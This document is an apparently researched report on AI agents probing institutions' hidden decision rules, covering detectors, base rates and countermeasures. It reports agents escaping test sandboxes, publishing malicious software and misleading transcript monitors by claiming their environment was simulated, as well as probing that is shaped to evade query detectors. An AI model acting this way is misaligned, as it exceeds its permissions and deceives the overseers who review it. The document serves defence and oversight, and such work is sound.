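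Li and colleagues tested this on four image collections with six kinds of attack, which together made up 1% of the traffic. The detector caught 96% of the attack queries and flagged 0.04% of the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from YouTube videos, while Blacklight flagged 32%. In a separate test without the neural network, the false alarm rate averaged 5.3%, so the pattern of links adds information beyond similarity.

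Loan applications suit this method in one respect, because an application that repeats all but one field of an earlier one probably derives from it. But a mortgage broker who reuses a template for all her clients would also create many such links. Li and colleagues' detector deletes its records every 24 hours to save memory, while a bank would have to keep them for months to connect applications that arrive weeks apart. The detector also needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that attacks succeeding within ten queries are hard to catch.

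### Comparing new requests with normal traffic

Queries used to copy a model needn't resemble one another or fall near a boundary. A detector can instead ask whether a batch of queries, taken together, looks like the company's normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published a detector of this kind in June. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the difference between two batches with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

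MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose queries in the old batch have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other. If the new batch comes from the same kind of customer, the average similarity among the new queries and the average between new and old queries will also be about 0.5, so the result is about 0.5 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.5), or zero. If the new queries have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.4 to the old ones, the result is 0.8 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.4), or 0.5.

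Normal batches also differ a little by chance, so the detector compares 1,000 pairs of them to measure how large those differences get. It flags a new batch if its average difference from 20 normal batches is larger than 95% of the differences within those pairs. The company doesn't need examples of attacks to set this up.

With 1,500 queries in a batch, the detector flagged 0.3% of normal batches and every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. It caught 94% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% when that share was 5%. It did much worse with smaller batches. In a test on some of the same attacks, it caught 1.2% of 100-query batches in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker. A factory that places three orders a week would take almost ten years to fill a 1,500-query batch.

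The detector also depends on a record of normal queries that contains no attacks. When attackers had sent 5% of the queries in that record, the detector flagged 63% of harmless batches but only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks, because the batches with attacks matched the record better than the harmless ones did. A bank that agents had already been probing for years could have the same problem. Even a bank with clean records would have to update them, since loan applications change whenever interest rates do.

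### What the October benchmark found

Liu and Dong later tested the same detector with a larger team. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares it with two older detectors. PRADA, from 2019, looks for unusual distances between queries, and SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of very similar queries. Both were designed for pictures, so the researchers adapted them to text.

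The detectors received two sets of 1,000 queries, each split into 20 batches of 50. One set came from an attack that generates its own queries. It started with three questions, used templates to generate 498 more from them, and added 499 follow-ups based on the answers. The other set came from a fixed pool of natural-looking queries. About 80% of the pool were prompts people had typed to chatbots, and the rest were mostly questions from public tests of knowledge and reasoning.

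| Detector | Generated batches flagged | Natural-looking batches flagged | Harmless batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 1 of 4 |

The best two detectors recognised every batch of generated queries and almost none of the natural-looking ones. Better tuning would probably not fix this. If an attacker sends the same questions as ordinary customers, they differ in what they do with the answers, and the detector has no data on that. The result is a practical counterpart to the proofs that some probing cannot be detected by any efficient observer.

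The result from the two sets also applies to more than two attacks. Four of the benchmark's six attacks take their queries from the same fixed pool and differ only in how they train the copy, so a detector that sees only the queries can't tell those four apart.

Attackers who use natural-looking queries may get a copy that resembles the original less closely. Liu and colleagues scored how similar each copy's answers were to the original's, on a scale where unrelated text gets about zero. With one pair of models, natural-looking queries produced a copy that scored 0.34, and generated queries produced one that scored 0.35. With another pair, the generated queries, which are detectable, worked noticeably better, scoring 0.14 compared with −0.02 for the natural-looking ones.

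The MMD detector caught every pure attack in June but missed every natural-looking batch in October. The smaller batches don't explain the misses, because the detector reliably caught batches of 50 generated queries. The difference more likely comes from the choice of attacks. In June, some attackers sent sentences based on Wikipedia to a model whose normal customers sent film reviews. Even a harmless customer who did that would look unusual. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *MISLEADER* that most defences assume attackers' queries will look out of place, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable because attackers can now use the same broad public data as everyone else.

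The October figures on false alarms are too coarse to use. The researchers kept only four harmless batches for this test, so a single mistake changes the false alarm rate by 25 percentage points. A detector that flags half of all harmless batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of these four. The finding about natural-looking queries is firmer, since it rests on 20 batches, but the benchmark tested only one pool of such queries.

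PRADA's results fit its earlier record on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong ran it in June with its original method of judging users, it flagged 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of attackers, so its flags did not help distinguish between them.

A purchasing agent loses more by making its requests look natural than someone copying a chatbot does, because without bisection it needs about 2,000 orders instead of ten. A detector that recognised only the unusual amounts in a bisection could therefore still slow an agent down, if it flagged them before the tenth order. More generally, senders who know how a detector works can often shape their requests to avoid it, though they usually learn less.

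### Why most flags could be wrong

Even if a detector performs well in tests, most of the accounts it flags in use can be innocent, because few customers are probing. If one account in 1,000 is probing, a supplier with 100,000 accounts has 100 probers and 99,900 innocent customers. A detector that catches 90% of probers and has a false alarm rate of 1% will flag 90 probers and 999 innocent customers, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct.

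Catching more probers barely helps. If the detector caught all 100, about 9% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False alarm rate | Probers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 90 | 300 | 23% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The detector can flag at most about nine in 10,000 innocent customers if half its flags are to be right. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.09%, the supplier would have to run the detector on about 3,300 innocent customers with no false alarms. Lee and colleagues had no false alarms on 600 harmless sequences, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5%. At 0.5%, about 15% of the supplier's flags would be right.

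How good a detector looks also depends on how common attacks are in the test. In Li and colleagues' main test, attacks made up 1% of the traffic, and 98% of the queries their detector flagged were attacks. If attacks had made up 0.1% of the traffic and the detector's error rates had stayed the same, about 71% of the flagged queries would have been attacks.

False alarms also add up over time. A supplier that checks every account once a month at a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 11% of its innocent customers at least once in a year, if the errors are independent.

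A second check can remove most of the false flags. If the supplier applies another test with the same error rates to the 1,089 flagged accounts, it will still flag 81 of the 90 probers but only about ten innocent customers, so 89% of the remaining flags will be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, so phoning the customer would be a better second check than another analysis of the same amounts.

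How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what the supplier does with a flag. If the account manager only asks the customer about its orders, it may be acceptable for 8% of flags to be right, but if she closes every flagged account, she will turn away 11 innocent customers for every prober.

### Requests spread over many accounts

An agent with ten accounts can complete a bisection by sending one order from each. A detector that examines each account separately would find only one unremarkable order per account. The original version of one 2020 detector had this weakness. Blacklight and the detector by Li and colleagues avoid it by comparing each request with those from every account. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, four attacks ran at the same time, hidden among harmless traffic. The detector caught 97% of the attack queries when all four attacks started from the same picture, and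 94% when they started from different ones.

Looking for near matches works less well for orders than for pictures. Each picture in the larger of Lee and colleagues' collections contains about 150,000 numbers, so two pictures are unlikely to nearly match by coincidence. An order for bearings may have only ten fields, and many factories buy the same bearings in the same quantities. Almost identical orders from two accounts are therefore very weak evidence that one person controls both.

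When a supplier pools all customers' orders and compares them with normal traffic, a small number of probes can be hard to detect. If 1,000 factories each place three orders a week, ten probes make up about 0.3% of the total. The June detector missed 41% of batches even when the attacker's share was 5%. When it flags a batch, it doesn't show which of the 1,500 queries caused the alarm, so the supplier would still have to find the sender.

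Requests spread over several institutions are even harder to connect. If ten banks buy the same software for scoring loans, an agent can send one application to each and combine the answers. Each bank would have a record of only one of the agent's applications. The software company could see all ten if its product sends application data back to it, much as Visa can see card tests spread over hundreds of merchants.

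A prober that uses many new accounts may not learn how the institution treats established customers, because new and old accounts may face different rules. It also needs a plausible customer for each account, which is easy only where the institution doesn't check who its customers are.

### Searching the agent's own records

A developer can see much that a bank can't, because an agent's transcript usually contains its instructions, its reasoning and every request it sent. If one agent applied to ten banks, all ten applications may be in the same transcript.

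Finding the right transcript is difficult, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises. The company wanted to publish quickly and used an AI agent for the search, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

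The first search failed because it didn't include the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then ran a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

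Running the search in two stages makes it affordable at this scale. If each review by Claude cost one cent, reading all 481 million transcripts would cost $4.8 million, while reading only the 9.2 million selected by the first stage would cost $92,000. But the second stage can't find incidents in transcripts that the first stage leaves out. The search found the four known cases again, which is encouraging, but the company designed it with those four in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that it would find incidents that look different.

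Base rates are a problem here too, because the four incidents involved only seven runs. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to check. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to analyse the incidents, and says its staff couldn't verify all of the graders' judgements. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the rate from any single grader.

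An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read transcripts after the event, would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Researchers then showed separate copies of the model each result from that run on its own, and the copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. In about 1% of its steps during the run, the model had clearly written that the system was real. Reviewers might therefore do better to read an agent's requests and the answers before its reasoning.

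The same search would need a different first stage to find probing. A purchasing agent visits its supplier's website on every job, so a filter that looks for web addresses would flag every job. The developer could look for repeated requests to one recipient in which only one field changes. That filter would also flag many honest customers, but the reviewer could then read why the field was changed, which the supplier can't do.

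These detection methods all depend on complete records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use stopped Anthropic's human feedback platforms from blocking dangerous exchanges and logging flagged ones. This lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, and afterwards the company could find those exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts. Sometimes the developer has no transcripts at all. For example, if a factory runs a downloaded model on its own computers, only the factory can check whether its agent has been probing.

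## What can institutions and developers change, and at what cost?

If most accounts a detector flags belong to honest customers, an institution may do better to make probing less useful to everyone than to try to identify the people doing it. It can charge for requests or limit their number, give answers that reveal less, or publish the rule so that nobody needs to probe for it. Developers can also stop some probes before they reach the institution. These measures usually place some burden on honest customers.

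### Fees, caps and identity checks

A small fee hardly affects a threshold search, because the search takes so few requests. Suppose an office that awards grants to small businesses starts charging $20 for each application. A consultant whose agent needs ten applications to find the cutoff pays $200 and can use the result for hundreds of clients. The 10,000 genuine applicants would pay $200,000 in total. If the fee deters 3% of them, 300 businesses lose the chance of a grant.

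A cap works better because it slows the prober down. If the office accepts only one application a month from each business, a ten-step bisection takes nine months, and the agent can't shorten it by sending several applications at once. But an applicant who forgot to attach a document also has to wait a month to correct the mistake. The office could spare most such applicants the wait by allowing three attempts in quick succession and applying the cap from the fourth.

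An agent can get around a cap by inventing ten businesses, so the office also has to verify who is applying. Verification can save honest applicants work if the office fills in details it already holds. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that more than 100 jurisdictions already have digital identity systems, though some are far more developed than others. However, identity checks shut out people who lack the right documents, and they don't stop real customers from pooling what they learn. A company that runs purchasing agents for 1,000 factories could find a supplier's limit by placing a few orders from each factory, without any false accounts.

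### How governments have handled AI-driven surges

Schmitz and colleagues study a different problem that has some of the same remedies. In what they call *agentic flooding*, AI agents make requests easier to send, and the resulting rise in the number or complexity of requests strains a public service. A tenant who files a 40-page complaint written by a chatbot adds to that strain, but wants to win rather than learn how the office decides. A prober may send only ten requests in a year, too few to strain the service.

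The study covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might have seen a surge in demand. Further model calls gathered and criticised the evidence, and a person checked the results. Each included case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or another reputable source that AI was involved. Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions. Officials pointed to AI in 58 of them.

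In 87% of the cases, the surge came from language models making sophisticated legal text easy to produce. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. People still seem to have found the right website and sent the text themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of surges caused by agents that navigate government sites on their own.

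This may partly reflect how the cases were chosen. An official can often recognise a chatbot's prose, but a short form filled in by an agent looks like one filled in by a person. The study also can't show how common surges are or how much of any increase AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those, demand began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

Governments responded in 56% of the cases, usually with narrow or non-binding steps such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, for instance to catch fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 they made it harder to send requests, and in 13 they made small changes to the service's design. Japanese authorities blocked some comments on an energy plan based on the sender's IP address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

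Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure whether these steps worked, but they expect such obstacles to stop most surges, as they have in the past. They worry that fees, in-person appointments and closed websites also put off poorer people and those who are less comfortable online, including many with a real claim. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places. Governments can impose obstacles quickly, but redesigning a service may take years, so Schmitz and colleagues urge them to identify exposed services, build in digital identity and settle what the law allows before a surge arrives.

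A measure that stops a surge of requests may do little about probing. A court that limited each person to 20 filings a year would stop somebody from sending thousands, but 20 filings are enough for two complete threshold searches.

### Answers that reveal less

In the bearings example, the delay revealed the threshold. The supplier could hold every confirmation until the next morning, but if nine orders in ten used to clear at once, most customers would wait unnecessarily. Or it could confirm every order immediately, have the account manager check the large ones overnight, and contact the customer only if she finds a problem. This would inconvenience honest customers only if the supplier had to withdraw an order it had already confirmed.

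Deliberately giving some wrong answers is a poor alternative. It turns away honest applicants, and an error rate of one in ten only doubles or triples the length of an efficient search for the decision rule.

*Random reviews* make knowing the limit less useful, though they don't hide it. Suppose the account manager also checks a random 5% of orders below $10,000. An agent that splits a $28,000 purchase into three equal orders then has a 14% chance of at least one review. If the manager checks 20%, the chance is 49%. If the supplier receives 2,700 small orders a week and each check takes ten minutes, checking 5% takes more than 22 hours of staff time a week. Checking 20% takes 90 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees.

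Randomness can also hurt the people an institution wants to approve. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) begins with the example of European banks, which report one safety ratio every month and another every quarter. Some banks reduced their liquid assets before the end of a quarter to improve the quarterly ratio, then restored them. Testing the ratios in an unpredictable order seems like a way to prevent this.

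In Qiu and Shan's model, an applicant must pass two tests and can alter its figures, at a cost, before each one. The agency wants to pass as many qualified applicants as possible and no unqualified ones. If the tests stay the same, randomizing their order passes fewer applicants of both kinds. But Qiu and Shan prove that the agency can always do at least as well with stricter tests in a known, fixed order. This result might not hold for an agency willing to pass some unqualified applicants.

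An institution can also *change its rule from time to time*. If the supplier secretly picks a new limit between $5,000 and $15,000 each month, an agent needs seven orders every month to find it to within $100. The changes also affect honest customers, because a factory that places an urgent $9,500 order based on last month's experience may now have to wait overnight.

Secrecy may also hurt the decision-maker. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight older rules get. Compared with publishing each rule, secrecy can raise the upper limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. This is a worst-case result, but it illustrates how people who are still adapting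 to a dropped rule can mislead an institution.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) similarly finds that, when rules are chosen at random, the decision-maker does better if people can see which rule it has picked before they respond. One of the paper's methods occasionally accepts everybody, which gives people no reason to disguise themselves and lets the decision-maker see what they are really like. The supplier could do this by approving every order in an announced week and recording how much customers buy when no limit applies. The finding about visible rules doesn't extend to random reviews, since a supplier that announced which orders it would check would lose most of the reviews' benefit.

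### The case for publishing the rule

Publishing the rule spares the supplier from handling test orders, because customers can read the rule instead of probing for it. It also lets customers plan around the overnight check. The supplier may not be able to keep the rule secret for long anyway. In Germany, a data-donation project collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring company.

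Publication can also make an institution's decisions more accurate, which is less obvious. The evidence comes from research on *strategic classification*, which studies rules that judge people who can change what the rule measures. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare a lender that publishes its rule with one that uses the same rule but leaves applicants to infer it from other people's results. The difference in the lender's error rate is the "price of opacity":

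price of opacity = error rate with the rule secret − error rate with the rule published

Suppose borrowers with a true credit score of at least 600 are good risks, and anybody can raise their score by up to 50 points through tricks that don't make them more likely to repay. A lender that expects this sets its cutoff at 650. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so every decision is correct.

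Now suppose the lender keeps its bar of 650 secret and applicants guess 640. Good borrowers with true scores between 600 and 640 raise them only to 640, and those between 640 and 650 think they have already done enough. The lender therefore rejects every good borrower with a true score below 650, even though the guess was only ten points too low. If applicants guess 660 instead, only good borrowers with true scores between 600 and 610 lose out, because they think they can't reach the bar.

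Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition under which secrecy always makes a lender less accurate. Suppose the lender's rule, when published, is wrong about 6% of applicants. Keeping the rule secret changes the outcome for some applicants because they guess it wrongly. Each change corrects a mistake if the applicant is in that 6% and creates a mistake otherwise. So if secrecy changes the outcome for more than 12% of applicants, it corrects mistakes for at most 6% and creates new ones for more than 6%.

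They then simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a site where people lend to each other. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, it still added about four points. Errors were measured against Prosper's own risk scores rather than actual repayment, and applicants' responses were simulated, so the size of the effect at a real lender could be quite different.

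Secrecy can sometimes help. Ghalme and colleagues found examples in which a lender that hid its rule made fewer mistakes than it would have made with even the best published rule. But this only works if applicants guess wrongly in a way that happens to suit the lender, and hiding the rule makes their guesses harder to predict.

### When a published rule invites gaming

Whether disclosure improves people's conduct depends on the easiest way to satisfy the rule. If a lender publishes that it rewards paying bills on time, some applicants will pay more of their bills on time and become better risks. If it publishes that it rewards holding several credit cards, applicants will open accounts they don't need. A lender can defend itself by raising the cutoff, as in the example above, but then a good borrower with a score of 600 has to use the same tricks to reach 650.

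The bearing supplier's limit is easy to game by splitting orders. The supplier could instead publish a rule that the account manager reviews any customer whose orders total more than $10,000 in a week. Three $9,300 orders in a week would then trigger a review, just as a single $28,000 order would. This would give the account manager more work, including reviewing a factory that really does need $4,000 of bearings three times a week.

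Some rules can't be made safe to publish by rewording them. If a tax authority published exactly which returns it audits, people would learn how to avoid an audit. Random selection is more useful here than secrecy, because it still works when everybody knows about it.

### Test channels and advance rulings

An institution that won't publish its whole rule can still let people ask about particular cases. The supplier could add a button to its portal that lets customers check whether an order would need a review without placing it. An agent could use the button to find the limit in ten clicks, without taking any of the account manager's time. The button would also make probing through the ordinary form easier to detect, because an honest customer would have little reason to place test orders there.

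A button of this kind can show only what the supplier's software would do. If the outcome depends on a person's judgement, the institution has to offer an advance ruling from an official, like those the Internal Revenue Service gives on planned transactions. These rulings take staff time, and if the institution charges for them, large companies will use them more than small ones. Officials may also give cautious answers if a ruling binds them later.

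Qiu and Shan's model suggests that talking to applicants before testing them can be worthwhile. They construct two versions of the testing procedure that together let through every qualified applicant. The agency, or its chatbot, asks applicants about their situation and assigns the version that suits their answers. It doesn't need to check those answers, because neither version is worth passing for an unqualified applicant, even one who lies.

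### Secrecy and the right to reasons

Many applicants have a legal right to know why an institution turned them down, so the institution cannot always give vaguer answers. Schmitz and colleagues list duties to give reasons among the constraints on how an agency can respond to a surge. The applicant's interest conflicts with the institution's here, because the reasons also help an agent find the decision rule.

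The conflict between explaining decisions and keeping the decision rule secret is smaller for a single applicant than for a group. A lender can tell a woman that her credit history is too short without telling her how it would have treated a thousand other people. But someone who collects a thousand such explanations can reconstruct much of the rule. Keeping the rule secret then mainly disadvantages people who have no agent, adviser or well-informed friends.

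The Prosper simulation shows how keeping a decision rule secret could harm good borrowers. Ghalme and colleagues assumed that applicants learned from the results of people up to two steps away in Prosper's social network. One woman would have got her loan if she had applied with her true details. But the lender had turned down all but one of the people she could learn from, so she misjudged its rule, changed her application and was rejected. When borrowers had few examples to learn from, secrecy led the lender to reject roughly half of the good borrowers it would have approved under a published rule.

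This is a strong argument for publishing the criteria for a loan or a permit rather than just explaining each refusal. It doesn't apply to rules that only decide whom the institution checks.

### Keeping experiments away from real offices

Developers can let agents practise on *simulated counterparts*, which are copies of websites and forms with nobody behind them. These prevent harm only if the agent can't leave them, and the model behind the visa applications did leave. In the break-ins Anthropic reported, a configuration error had connected supposedly simulated exercises to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

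In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, limiting its network traffic to a list of approved addresses. An agent limited in this way can't reach the real form if its practice form fails to load. Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

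A simulated supplier's realism also depends on its developer, who can easily copy an order form but will find it harder to copy the account manager's judgement. An agent that has practised only on simulated suppliers may therefore deal badly with the real account manager. Even after practising in simulation, a purchasing agent must eventually place real orders.

*Approval before submission* applies to legitimate requests as well as probes. If the factory's manager spends a minute approving each of 150 orders a year, that takes two and a half hours. The harder problem is recognizing a probe, because a $9,400 order looks reasonable on its own. She would be more likely to notice one if the agent had to show her each proposed order alongside what the factory needs and the agent's recent orders to the same supplier. If an agent files thousands of forms a week, a person could check only a sample.

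Software can do some of this checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A slightly oversized order for bearings would probably not trigger it. Developers could address that case more easily by telling the agent not to place orders to test a supplier's rules. The agencies' guidance also recommends stating clearly what a task includes and excludes, which might have prevented the false homicide tip.

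*Labelling agent traffic* would help a supplier learn what is normal for agents instead of judging them by human buying habits. A plain tag, like the one on some of the school statistics requests, isn't enough because anyone can add one. A developer could instead sign each request cryptographically, so the supplier can verify which company's agent sent it and know whom to contact. Agents that mean to deceive will leave the signature off. Labelling could also harm honest agents, since an institution that can recognise agents can block them all, including one that helps a disabled person fill in a form.

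*Limits on memory between tasks* stop an agent from accumulating knowledge about a supplier over months. But a purchasing agent that forgets the $10,000 limit may search for it again on every job, so the supplier could receive more test orders than before. The agent may also forget useful things, such as how long deliveries take. A developer could instead let each factory's agent remember its own dealings but prevent agents from different factories from pooling what they learn. That would protect institutions from the most powerful kind of learning, and each customer would lose little. However, it would also prevent agents from working out together that a rumoured rule doesn't exist.

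### Reporting what agents did

On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications and other incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm and work with those affected to prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force's leaders wrote. Curi and colleagues report that the demand applies to all AI companies, but that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce it or penalise companies that fail to comply.

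The statement also doesn't define an incident or specify how many hours "immediately" allows. The task force later put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

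Quick reporting helps only once a company knows what happened. In the case of the homicide tip, full compliance with a duty to report immediately would have removed only the last nine of the 81 days before the police found out. The agencies' guidance may help an institution like the bearing supplier more, because developers who follow it will set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. The supplier could use that channel to ask whether a strange series of orders came from a test.

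Companies also have a reason to write guarded reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Protection from regulators can make reports more candid, but it also weakens the penalty for carelessness. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports that the task force has recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cybersecurity incidents in good faith. That proposal is for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, not for developers whose agents cause trouble.

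Much probing might not count as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent compromises limits or safeguards set by its own operator by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If the factory's manager tells the agent to find the supplier's review limit, the agent is following instructions. If it tests the limit on its own initiative, it has bypassed the supplier's safeguards, but not necessarily the factory's. The definition includes implicit policies, and the guidance gives unauthorised dealings with outsiders as an example, so a factory that never wanted test orders could reasonably report them. But it would first have to notice them, and these voluntary practices would give the supplier no right to be told.
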